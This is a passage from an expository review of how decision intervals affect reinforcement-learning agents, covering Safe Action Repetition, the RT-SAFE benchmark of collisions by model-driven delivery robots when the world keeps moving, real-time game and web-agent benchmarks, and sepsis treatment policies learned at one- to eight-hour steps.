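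Like the chunk methods, FiGAR-C can't stop an action early. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with an alarm that goes off at a random moment during a one-second run. The agent must respond within a short time limit. If the limit is 10 ms, an agent that fixes its durations in advance can never commit to an action for more than 10 ms, so it has to make at least 100 decisions. An agent that can react when the alarm goes off needs only two. The extra decisions also make learning noisier, by the same reasoning as in their variance theorem.

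Their own method, Safe Action Repetition, lets the policy output an action and a radius d. The agent repeats the action as long as

average change in the state since the decision ≤ d

The average covers all the agent's readings, such as joint angles and speeds, scaled to comparable units. If something pushes the robot far enough from its earlier state, the repetition ends and the agent makes a new decision. The method reduces how often the agent makes decisions, but the agent still has to measure the state at every original step. In the main experiments, each repetition lasted at most 50 ms.

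Park and colleagues trained new agents at each decision interval, rescaling the discount factor and episode length, so they did not test one frozen policy at several rates. On eight simulated robots, with intervals from 0.5 to 50 ms, returns mostly stayed similar as the interval got shorter. At the shortest intervals, their agents made about 17.6 times fewer decisions on average than agents trained with Deep Advantage Updating.

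Park and colleagues tested random disturbances at the shortest interval for each robot, between 0.5 and 2 ms. They applied random forces to the robot's body, stronger forces that the agent could sense, or random errors in the agent's actions, each with a 5 percent chance per decision step. Safe Action Repetition earned higher returns than FiGAR-C in most of these tests, often by a wide margin.

A test with an inverted pendulum helps explain the difference. As disturbances became more frequent, FiGAR-C learned to choose shorter durations, but the regions learned by Safe Action Repetition did not shrink. Those regions were large when the pendulum moved slowly and small when it moved fast and was more likely to fall.

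The word "safe" in the method's name refers to a region of states in which the agent keeps repeating its action, not to a safety constraint. The agent learns the size of that region from reward alone, with no safety cost, limit on such a cost or set of forbidden states. The experiments measured returns, not collisions or excessive forces. The agent has a reason to avoid a fall that ends the episode, because it would lose future reward, but a collision that doesn't reduce reward would not shrink the region. Park and colleagues note that uses such as autonomous driving may need methods that put reducing risk ahead of reward.

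Averaging over all readings can also hide a dangerous change. The simulated four-legged "ant" has 111 readings and the largest allowed radius is 0.5, so one reading could change by 55 scaled units without ending the repetition if the others stayed the same. If that reading were the distance to a person, only the 50 ms time limit would force a new decision. An engineer would have to monitor such a distance separately and make any safety margin cover the longest time the agent can go without a new decision, rather than the average.

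## Safety tests in which the world moves while the model decides

The robot tests described so far mostly measured success rather than collisions, and many simulators pause the world while the model computes. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) runs the same agents through the same simulated streets twice, once with the world paused during each decision and once with it moving, and counts the collisions.

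### The same streets, paused and running

The agent is a delivery robot controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The robot follows pavements and crossings to a destination. At each decision, the model receives camera images, the direction of the next waypoint and feedback on its recent actions, then picks one of 16 actions: seven moves of 1, 2 or 4 metres, six turns and three waits. The robot travels at 2 metres per second, so a move takes between half a second and two seconds.

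The streets contain pedestrians, cars, loose objects and slippery or uneven patches. The simulator records every collision, contact with a hazard and traffic violation. An arrival counts as safe only if none of these happen during the trip.

In the paused version, the world moves only while the robot carries out its action, so the agent decides about once every 1.3 seconds of simulated time. In the running version, pedestrians and cars also keep moving while the model decides, so the interval between decisions is the response latency plus the duration of the action, or about 20 seconds on average. The paused version therefore tests a model, with its weights frozen, at roughly 15 times the decision rate it would have on a real street.

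Xu, Ren and colleagues tested eight models on 36 routes in the densest of three traffic settings, which gives 288 matched pairs of trips.

| Result | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Arrived safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions per trip while the robot acted | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Collisions per trip while the model decided | 0 | 34.31 |
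| Trips ended by a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 |
| Decisions per trip | 46.4 | 59.7 |

When the world kept moving while the model decided, only 2 of the 288 trips were safe, compared with 57 when the world paused. About 84 percent of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was deciding. Judged by arrivals alone, the moving world appeared to make no difference.

The arrival rate is a poor measure of safety here because a robot can bump into dozens of pedestrians and still arrive. Only a few events end a trip early, and every failed trip in both versions ended in a collision with a vehicle. These collisions, the most serious accidents, were slightly rarer in the running world (17, versus 25 in the other version), but the difference could be due to chance.

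### What the collision counts mean

The twelvefold rise in collisions is per trip, and the robot spent about 15 times as long on the street in the running world. The models spent about 19 minutes per trip deciding, while a whole trip in the paused world took little more than a minute of simulated time. A rough estimate from the published averages gives two to three collisions per minute in the paused world and about two in the running one, so the street was no more dangerous per minute.

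The count also treats all contacts alike, whether a pedestrian walks into a waiting robot or a robot drives into a pedestrian at 2 metres per second. The simulator can count one long contact several times, which probably inflates the figures for slow models most. The safe-arrival rate avoids this repeated counting because a single contact makes a trip unsafe.

Collisions during actions nearly doubled, from 3.31 to 6.38 per trip. Part of this increase comes from the larger number of decisions, but collisions per action also rose by about half. That would be expected if the robot acts on an image many seconds old, because a pedestrian who was 10 metres away when the camera took the picture may now be directly in front of the robot.

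The recovery rule complicates this comparison. After a collision during an action, the robot loses six seconds while the world keeps moving, so one collision can lead to others. The simulator assigns any further contact in that time to the same action. The rule is the same in both versions, but robots that collide more often spend more time recovering. Contacts during a decision cause no such delay. The benchmark's designers chose the six-second delay, and a different value would change the counts.

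### Exposure during decisions

The models differ greatly in speed. The next table lists their results on the 36 dense routes, ordered by collisions in the running world. Time spent deciding is the average latency multiplied by the average number of decisions.

| Model | Latency | Decisions per trip | Time spent deciding | Collisions, paused | Collisions, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 s | 56.3 | 5 min | 3.28 | 18.94 |
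| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 s | 55.0 | 5 min | 4.53 | 20.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.7 s | 55.6 | 7 min | 2.53 | 29.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.6 s | 69.8 | 15 min | 2.83 | 33.03 |
| Inkling | 31.2 s | 43.5 | 23 min | 1.22 | 36.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 s | 72.9 | 12 min | 5.42 | 36.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.8 s | 57.3 | 41 min | 4.00 | 71.03 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 s | 67.5 | 43 min | 2.69 | 78.36 |

Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused world but came fifth in the running one. Grok fell from third place to last, and Sonnet rose from seventh to second. The rank correlation between the two rankings is about −0.05, so for these eight models the paused results were practically no help in predicting which would collide least in the running world.

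Small differences in the table mean little. When Xu, Ren and colleagues repeated eight of the routes with different pedestrians and traffic, the standard deviation of DeepSeek's average was 19 collisions, and that of Sol's was only 2. But Grok's drop to last place is much too large for this variation to explain.

Xu, Ren and colleagues multiply latency by the number of decisions and call the result exposure, because it approximates how long the robot is in the street while the model decides. When results are averaged over all three traffic densities, exposure explains 93.4 percent of the variation in collisions across models, compared with 78.4 percent for latency alone. A straight line fitted to their published averages gives about 14 collisions per trip plus roughly one for each minute of exposure.

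However, that fit depends mostly on Grok and DeepSeek. Among the other six models, exposure explains only about a fifth of the variation. Inkling also had about ten fewer collisions than the line predicts, perhaps because it chose better actions.

The experiment didn't vary latency and the number of decisions independently. The models differed in speed, behavior and skill. A collision can also increase exposure to further collisions, because a blocked robot may need extra decisions. A stronger test would use one model, add artificial delays of different lengths, and separately limit how far the robot may move per decision.

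### Why shorter moves can add risk

Agents chose shorter moves when the world kept running while they decided. Moves of 4 metres fell from 32.7 to 15.2 percent of choices, while moves of 1 metre rose from 7.2 to 14.8 percent. Each move requires another decision, so choosing shorter moves may be less cautious than it looks.

Suppose a robot has to travel 60 metres and its model takes 10 seconds to make each decision. With 4-metre moves, it needs 15 decisions, which take 150 seconds. With 1-metre moves, it needs 60, which take 600 seconds. It drives for 30 seconds in both cases.

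The shorter moves have little benefit at this latency. The robot's last image is 12 seconds old at the end of a 4-metre move and 10.5 seconds old at the end of a 1-metre move. The shorter moves therefore make the robot's oldest information about 12 percent fresher, but quadruple its exposure.

If the model answered in 0.1 seconds, the same choice would be sensible. The image would be 2.1 seconds old at the end of a long move and 0.6 seconds old at the end of a short one, and the extra decisions would take only 4.5 seconds in total. The same trade-off applies to a short execution horizon for a robot arm, where more frequent observations help only if the model processes each one quickly.

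Grok changed the most. Its share of 4-metre moves fell from 50.8 to 9.1 percent, and its decisions per trip rose from 38 to 68. At 38 seconds per decision, the 30 extra decisions added about 19 minutes of exposure.

The running clock may not be the only reason for the shorter moves, because the two versions also used different prompts. In the running world, models were warned that longer movements increase exposure to moving obstacles and advised to choose safer actions in busy scenes. In the paused world, they were told that nothing would move while they decided. When Xu, Ren and colleagues compared choices made at similar distances from obstacles and after similar collision feedback, six of the eight models still made fewer 4-metre moves in the running world. Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain the change, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the clock from that of the prompt.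 If the prompt caused the shift, its safety advice may have increased collisions.

### More reasoning and more collisions

Language models can usually spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. In the running world, the eight models averaged 40.7 collisions per trip with each provider's default reasoning setting and 62.0 with the highest setting tested. Collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions during decisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Arrivals barely changed, from 94.1 to 94.8 percent, while safe arrivals fell from 0.7 percent to zero.

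The averages hide different patterns:

| Model and reasoning effort | Latency | Decisions per trip | Collisions while deciding | Collisions while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, low | 3.5 s | 80.7 | 13.9 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet, default | 5.2 s | 55.0 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Sonnet, maximum | 24.2 s | 56.0 | 44.7 | 1.8 |
| Fable, low | 2.8 s | 113.6 | 19.3 | 6.0 |
| Fable, default | 5.8 s | 56.3 | 13.6 | 5.4 |
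| Fable, maximum | 51.9 s | 51.6 | 60.7 | 4.2 |
| Sol, low (default) | 10.2 s | 72.9 | 29.2 | 7.5 |
| Sol, medium | 9.3 s | 60.2 | 24.6 | 3.6 |
| Sol, maximum | 13.0 s | 53.8 | 29.0 | 2.5 |

Sonnet shows the trade-off most clearly. More reasoning steadily improved its actions, and collisions during those actions fell from 24.3 to 1.8. But at maximum effort, its long decisions caused more collisions than its better actions prevented.

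Fable answered twice as fast at low effort as at its default but needed twice as many decisions, so its exposure was about five minutes per trip either way. At maximum effort, it made slightly more progress per decision, 1.88 metres instead of 1.69, but took nine times as long to make each one, so its exposure rose to about 45 minutes.

Sol had fewer collisions at medium or maximum effort than at its default. The extra reasoning slowed it only a little and reduced the number of decisions it made. More reasoning can therefore improve safety if it eliminates enough decisions to offset the delay.

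Of the eight models, five had the fewest collisions at their lowest effort, three at the middle setting, and none at the highest. Inkling had fewer collisions overall at low effort than at its default, but 7 of its 36 low-effort trips ended in a vehicle collision, compared with 2 at the default.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap, gives a decision interval of several to forty seconds for robots directed by frontier models. It proposes training these models to make the best decision they can before a deadline, and testing them without pausing the world while they decide.

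### A policy trained for a three-second delay

Xu, Ren and colleagues also trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, for the running world. They first recorded trips by a planning program that could read the simulator's exact state, including pedestrians' speeds. The model learned from these recordings and from its own later trips, but it received only camera images and ordinary text. Each decision took a fixed three seconds in both training and testing.

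The reward was 1 per metre of progress, with a penalty of 10 for a collision during an action, 5 for one during a decision, and 0.1 per second. Training therefore penalised waiting. Tests covered 16 tasks on two new maps, each with two versions of the traffic, at the lowest density.

| Method | Arrived | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained model | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.62 m |
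| Imitating the planning program | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 m |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 m |

The policy trained by reinforcement learning needs about 34 decisions (102 seconds) per 100 metres, compared with 48 decisions (144 seconds) for the imitating policy. Exposure time therefore fell by about 30 percent, but collisions fell by 70 percent, so most of the improvement must come from choosing better actions or safer places to stop.

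Vehicle collisions didn't improve in the same way. Both trained policies had them in about one trip in eight. With only 32 trips per method, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

These results apply to a three-second delay. They don't show whether the policy would stay as safe if a busy computer took six seconds to answer or a faster one took half a second. If each action lasts about 1.5 seconds, retraining with a one-second delay and the same discount of 0.98 per decision would shorten the planning horizon from nearly four minutes to about two.

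### Other tests with a running clock

Several other benchmarks compare paused and running worlds, but they measure progress or success instead of safety. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six simple video games. The paper compares GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds to answer, with Jev, which picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

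In these games the last command stays active until the next one arrives, whereas the robot in RT-Safe finishes its move and waits. In one RealtimeBench game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the observation. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake advanced every 667 milliseconds, so the snake moved forward before turning and soon hit an obstacle. The safety of a slow decision on a real machine also depends on what the machine does while the model decides. A stationary delivery robot may be a nuisance, but a car that holds its speed for 19 seconds would be far more dangerous.

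The score in RealtimeBench is the furthest progress in each attempt, and a later crash doesn't reduce it. An agent that crashes just after reaching its best position therefore scores as much as one that stops there safely.

One solution is to do the slow reasoning in advance. Pan and colleagues let GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games and write short instructions for it. Jev then played alone, and its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

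Agents can also write a program that reacts for them, and it can respond much faster than the model that wrote it. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested AI coding agents on 54 simulated robot tasks, each in a paused and a running version. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 tasks paused and 17 running, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5. In the paused version, agents mostly sent commands directly and checked each result before sending the next. In the running version, 97 percent of the attempts examined used a program.

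RT-Safe doesn't allow this because every action requires a new answer from the model. Its results may therefore overstate the danger of robots that have a fast safety controller underneath the slow model. But the program would need its own safety tests, and Wang, Wang and colleagues did not compare collisions between the two versions.

When a task has a time limit, a slow agent gets fewer actions, whereas in RT-Safe it makes as many decisions as it needs and spends longer in the street. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) simulates fires, floods and storms in which an agent has to rescue valuable objects before they are lost. GPT-3.5 took 2.5 seconds per answer and managed 11 actions on average, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 13 seconds and managed 4.

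Every language model rescued a smaller share of the value when the simulation kept running while it decided. In the fires, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share fell from 77 to 10 percent, while a simple rule-based agent's rose from 33 to 35 percent. These are older models, but the rankings changed for the same reason as in RT-Safe. The best agent under these conditions acted immediately on a cached plan while a language model checked the plan in the background. It rescued 44 percent of the value, averaged over all three hazards.

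### Training under time pressure

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn when to stop thinking. They trained a small language model to play Snake and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross busy roads. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. The game advanced every 400 tokens at the lowest time pressure tested and every 50 at the highest.

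An agent trained in games that paused while it decided lost at least 97 percent of its reward as time pressure rose from the lowest to the highest level. Its good behavior at one decision rate did not carry over to another. The new training method limited the loss to 18 percent on familiar kinds of task and 31 percent on a new kind.

The method has three parts, which Schneider and colleagues added one at a time in Snake. When the game updated every 100 tokens, the agent trained in paused games earned 0.03 of the reward on familiar tasks. Training in running games raised this to 0.54. Showing the agent new states while it was still reasoning raised it to 0.57, and starting with slow games and gradually speeding them up raised it to 0.90.

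Each training run ended at the same time pressure as its test, so the results show that an agent can adapt to a particular pace, but not that one agent can handle every pace. The experiment also measured reward rather than safety violations.

### When a faster model does worse

A faster model can reduce the harm from delay, but engineers often speed up a model by reducing its computation, which can make its actions worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *The Speedup Paradox* that the worse actions can cancel the benefit of the speed.

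When objects stand still, the time a robot needs for a task is:

T = N · (T_inf + n · T_act)

Here N is the number of action chunks the robot needs, T_inf is the time the model takes to compute one chunk, and each chunk contains n actions that last T_act each. A faster model reduces T_inf, but if its actions are worse, the robot needs more attempts and N rises. For example, if a faster model cuts the total time per chunk from 2 seconds to 1.5 but raises N from 20 to 30, the robot finishes in 45 seconds instead of 40. RT-Safe also calculates exposure by multiplying the time per decision by the number of decisions.

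Wang, Chen and colleagues varied the number of refinement steps per chunk on a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a box. On a fast graphics card, the arm took about 20 percent longer with the fewest steps tested than with ten. On a slower onboard computer, five steps were best, and ten took about 10 percent longer.

When objects move, a faster but less accurate model can be better. The arm also had to grasp a cube on a conveyor belt. On a slow onboard computer, the arm scored 45 out of 60 with four refinement steps and 26 with sixteen. On the fast card, it scored 50 with sixteen steps and 48 with four. It scored zero on both computers with a single step, the fastest setting.

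The best setting therefore depends on the computer as well as on the task. Moving a tested policy to cheaper, slower hardware increases its latency, so the old setting may no longer be the best even though the network is unchanged. These experiments measured completion time and success, so they don't show whether the setting with the highest success also causes the fewest collisions.

### Software agents

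Similarly, a software agent may read a price, a medical appointment or a permission and act on it after a person or another program has changed it. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents.

No study seems to have run real models as software agents in matched paused and running environments and counted their harmful actions, as RT-Safe did for robots. The existing timing tests measure success. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from RealtimeBench, tests agents on 30 web tasks, such as buying a ticket before it sells out, and 20 games. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70 percent of all tasks when the world paused and in 14 percent when the world kept running.

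Slow servers don't explain the whole drop. Tang and colleagues also used a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens, regardless of the server's speed, and Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in only 30 percent of tasks. With less reasoning, it reached 44 percent on this clock. Kimi K3 instead improved with more reasoning, from 24 to 36 percent. When the world paused, more reasoning helped all six models in this comparison.

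*ARE* (2025), which introduces a platform for testing software agents, found a similar gap with older models. On its time-sensitive tasks, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort succeeded in 34.4 percent of cases when every action took one simulated second, and in none when its real computing time was counted instead.

Answering faster doesn't help an agent that never rechecks its information. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed the location of a clinic session after the agent had seen it but before it confirmed a booking. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly without further information, 2 with a reminder to check, and 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location. The agent's own requests to the website triggered the change, so it would have happened no matter how quickly the model answered.

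*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest safety evidence. It covers 16 operations on computer systems, such as deleting a file or granting access. When another program had the chance to change the data just before the agent's action took effect, 45.5 percent of unprotected actions were unsafe. The actions were scripted and the changes deliberately placed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often such accidents happen. Other runs left gaps of 0.05 and 0.3 seconds between reading and acting, but these also used scripted agents, and many language models take much longer to answer.

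They also tested safeguards that check the data at the moment of the action. One blocked the action whenever the record's version number had changed. It prevented every unsafe action in the main test, but it also blocked 80 percent of the actions that were still safe despite a change elsewhere in the system or in the record. Another checked only the facts that made the action safe, such as whether an approval was still valid. It also prevented every unsafe action, and it blocked none of the safe ones.

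Such a check works whether the model took one second or forty, because it uses current data instead of what the model saw earlier. But it covers only the conditions that its designers wrote down. In a separate test, it stopped none of the five hazards outside those conditions.

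## Hospital records cut into one-, two-, four- and eight-hour decisions

Testing a treatment policy on patients at a new decision rate could harm them, so researchers usually learn the policy from hospital records and use other records to estimate how well it would have worked. They have done this most often for sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

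Most of this research uses a four-hour decision interval. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues popularized it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), although at least one earlier study had used it. Their AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they called four hours "quite coarse" and described it as a first compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

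### What a long step hides

A program divides a record into steps by combining everything in each time window into one observation. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 1 pm, a nurse starts a vasopressor at 1:15, and the pressure recovers. In a window from noon to 4 pm, the average pressure may look almost normal, so the record shows a high dose for a patient who hardly seemed to need it.

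Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, found that this kind of averaging can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. In their simulation, low measurements made treatment more likely. When they averaged the measurements over windows of 20 or 25 time steps, a model estimated one positive effect of the treatment as negative. The estimates were accurate without averaging or when treatment did not depend on the measurements.

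Long windows also hide how quickly patients received their treatment. A litre of fluid given in one hour, with none in the next seven, looks the same in an eight-hour record as 125 mL an hour throughout. For vasopressors, researchers usually record the highest dose in each window, so ten minutes at a high dose can look like eight hours at that dose. A policy that repeats the recorded dose for the whole window could give far more of the drug than the original patients received.

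### One-hour steps changed the learned policy

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained policies on the same 7,956 sepsis patients with one-hour and four-hour steps. They argue that shorter steps would be better with unlimited data, because each observation would be closer to what the doctor knew when choosing the treatment. When data is limited, the extra flexibility of shorter steps can make the learned policy unstable.

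With four-hour steps, the policy recommended vasopressors 40 percent more often and fluid alone 34 percent less often. But when Lu and colleagues summarised each patient's history with a different standard network, four-hour steps mainly affected fluids. The policy used 20 percent more fluid overall and recommended the maximum dose more than twice as often. They had no medical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

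Repeating the training from different random starting points also produced policies that recommended quite different vasopressor doses but had similar estimated values. The estimates therefore could not be used to identify the best policy.

### The same patients at four decision rates

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, made a more controlled comparison. They divided the records of 18,377 intensive-care stays, each covering up to 80 hours around the start of sepsis, into steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They used the same procedure for each step size: one network summarised the patient's history, another model estimated how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, and a form of Q-learning chose among the treatments that doctors used often enough.

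The policy chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. Sun and Tang scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step. For example, the middle level is 125 to 250 mL for a one-hour step and 500 to 1,000 mL for a four-hour step, which is the same hourly rate. The vasopressor levels are already rates, so they stay the same.

To compare policies on the same test data, Sun and Tang also scored each policy on records divided at other intervals. When they scored a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated each of its actions for four steps. When they scored a one-hour policy on four-hour data, the policy received only one observation per step, so they assumed that it repeated its first action for all four hours. This removes the main advantage of a one-hour policy, which is that it can change the dose every hour.

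### Why shorter steps make the score noisier

Estimating how well a policy would work from data collected under another policy is called off-policy evaluation. Sun and Tang's main method, importance weighting, gives each past patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of (policy's probability of the recorded treatment / doctors' probability of it)

The policy's estimated value is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. A patient's weight, w, is large if their doctors mostly did what the policy recommends, and close to zero otherwise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

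The formula multiplies one factor per step, so the weights become more uneven with more steps. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment 90 percent of the time at every step. In Sun and Tang's scoring, the policy follows its own recommendation 90 percent of the time and otherwise copies the doctors' choices. Each match then multiplies the weight by 1.1 and each mismatch by 0.1. The table applies this invented example to 80-hour stays and a test set of 2,757 patients, about the size of Sun and Tang's.

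| Decision interval | Steps in 80 hours | Chance that every step matches | Approximate effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 10 | 35% | 1,165 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 12% | 492 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 1.5% | 88 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 0.02% | 3 |

Real data may be less extreme, because doctors often continue the same dose from one hour to the next, which makes them easier to match over short steps. But the noise can be hard to detect. In an example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights rises from 2.8 for 4 steps to 5.8 billion for 64. Yet when the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated runs, the estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the runs that cause most of the variance were too rare to appear.

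Sun and Tang limit each weight to 1.438^H, where H is the number of steps. For an 80-hour stay, the limit is about 38 with eight-hour steps and 4 trillion with one-hour steps, so it controls extreme weights much less at short intervals. Another common remedy weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, 2017) proposes evaluating policies whose actions last longer, which reduces the number of decisions but may make the policy slower to react.

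### Estimated survival

Sun and Tang's reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the estimated value is roughly a survival percentage. The doctors' treatment has a value of 94.1. The table gives the learned policies' estimated values, with effective sample sizes in brackets.

| Policy learned at | Scored on 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
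| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang chose a separate policy for each cell, so the four results in a row may come from different policies. They conclude that the policies learned at one and two hours were the best and most stable overall. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Within each column, all four 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, and 15 of the 16 intervals in the table include the doctors' 94.1.

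Only 5.9 percent of the patients died, so an effective sample of 48 would contain about three deaths. One more death would lower estimated survival by about two percentage points, more than the difference between many of the policies.

The ranking changed when Sun and Tang used a learning setup in which a neural network estimated the doctors' choices. The policies in the table had learned with a fixed model that estimates those choices from similar patients. In the new setup, the four-hour policy rose from last place to first on eight-hour data, with a value of 97.1. On two-hour data, the eight-hour policy had the highest value, 96.9, but that estimate came from an effective sample of only about two patients.

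A likely reason is that Sun and Tang used the fixed model for scoring in both setups. In the first, that model also limited what the policy could learn, which kept the policy close to treatments the scoring could evaluate. In the second, the policy could prefer treatments that were rare under the scoring model, so few patients' records matched the policy. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well the two models of the doctors agree, rather than which interval is better for patients.

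Sun and Tang also used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value with a learned Q-function instead of importance weights. For the policies in the table, it gave identical values at all four learning intervals on four-hour data, and did the same on eight-hour data. Several of its other estimates lie outside their confidence intervals, so it can't reliably rank the policies.

Almost all the policies most often recommended a low dose of fluid and no vasopressor, but their overall distribution of doses differed substantially from the doctors'. The AI Clinician, by contrast, would have given test patients vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while their doctors did so 17 percent of the time.

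### The horizon changed along with the interval

Sun and Tang trained every policy with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so changing the interval also changed the planning horizon. The following figures are calculated from their settings and do not appear in their paper.

| Decision interval | Weight of survival 80 hours away | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.45 | 100 hours |
| 2 hours | 0.67 | 200 hours |
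| 4 hours | 0.82 | 400 hours |
| 8 hours | 0.90 | 800 hours |

The discount favors treatments that shorten the stay in intensive care, because some patients leave before 80 hours. If every record lasted 80 hours, the discount would reduce the value of all treatments equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

In an invented example, one treatment gives a 90 percent chance of survival and ends the stay after 40 hours, while another gives a 98 percent chance but takes 80 hours. With eight-hour steps, their discounted values are 85.6 and 88.6, so the agent chooses the slower treatment, which saves more patients. With one-hour steps, the values are 60.2 and 43.9, so the agent chooses the faster treatment, as it would with two-hour or four-hour steps.

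This makes it harder to interpret any comparison between policies learned at different intervals, including the finding that one- and two-hour policies did best. They could have done better because of the shorter steps, the shorter horizon or both. The problem does not affect comparisons between the two learning setups at the same interval. The scoring used no discount, so it did not give survivors with shorter stays a higher reward.

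Under the rescaling rule, a discount of 0.99 at four hours becomes 0.9975 at one hour, 0.995 at two and 0.980 at eight, so survival 80 hours away has a weight of 0.82 at every interval. Because the records are finite, the researchers could also have trained without a discount.

Komorowski and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. With four-hour steps, a death after 72 hours has a weight of 0.83, but with one-hour steps its weight would be only 0.49. Papers still copy the 0.99 from earlier work, including *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

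### Why a high estimate does not make a dose safe

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. If the records don't fully capture how sick a patient was, treatment can look harmful. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Few such patients had gone untreated, so the data contained little evidence of how dangerous withholding treatment would be.

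The same mistake can occur in the scoring. With one form of importance weighting, a policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best, because only patients who had needed neither treatment counted towards its score. For a learned policy with four-hour steps, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients.

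The AI Clinician study also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the model's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for policies of random treatment and no treatment, so this pattern is not good evidence that a policy is safe.

Using fewer decisions doesn't remove this bias. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drug treatment for 44,894 stroke patients, with only two decisions per patient. A learned policy appeared to improve on the doctors' choices by 0.0101 on the study's outcome scale (p = 0.0002). After Rhee adjusted the reward for how sick the patients were at the start, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

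Even an accurate survival estimate would not show that each dose is safe. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and blood vessels. Sun and Tang's reward counts such harm only if the patient dies before the record ends. They set no separate safety penalty or limit on the total dose. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly for patients.

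Harm can also occur between decisions. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the policy choose both the treatment and the time until the next decision. It tightens the safety conditions at each decision so that meeting them keeps the patient safe until the next one with high probability. The margins added to barrier functions serve the same purpose. In the paper's experiments, this method was safer and more effective than making the same kind of decisions at equal intervals.
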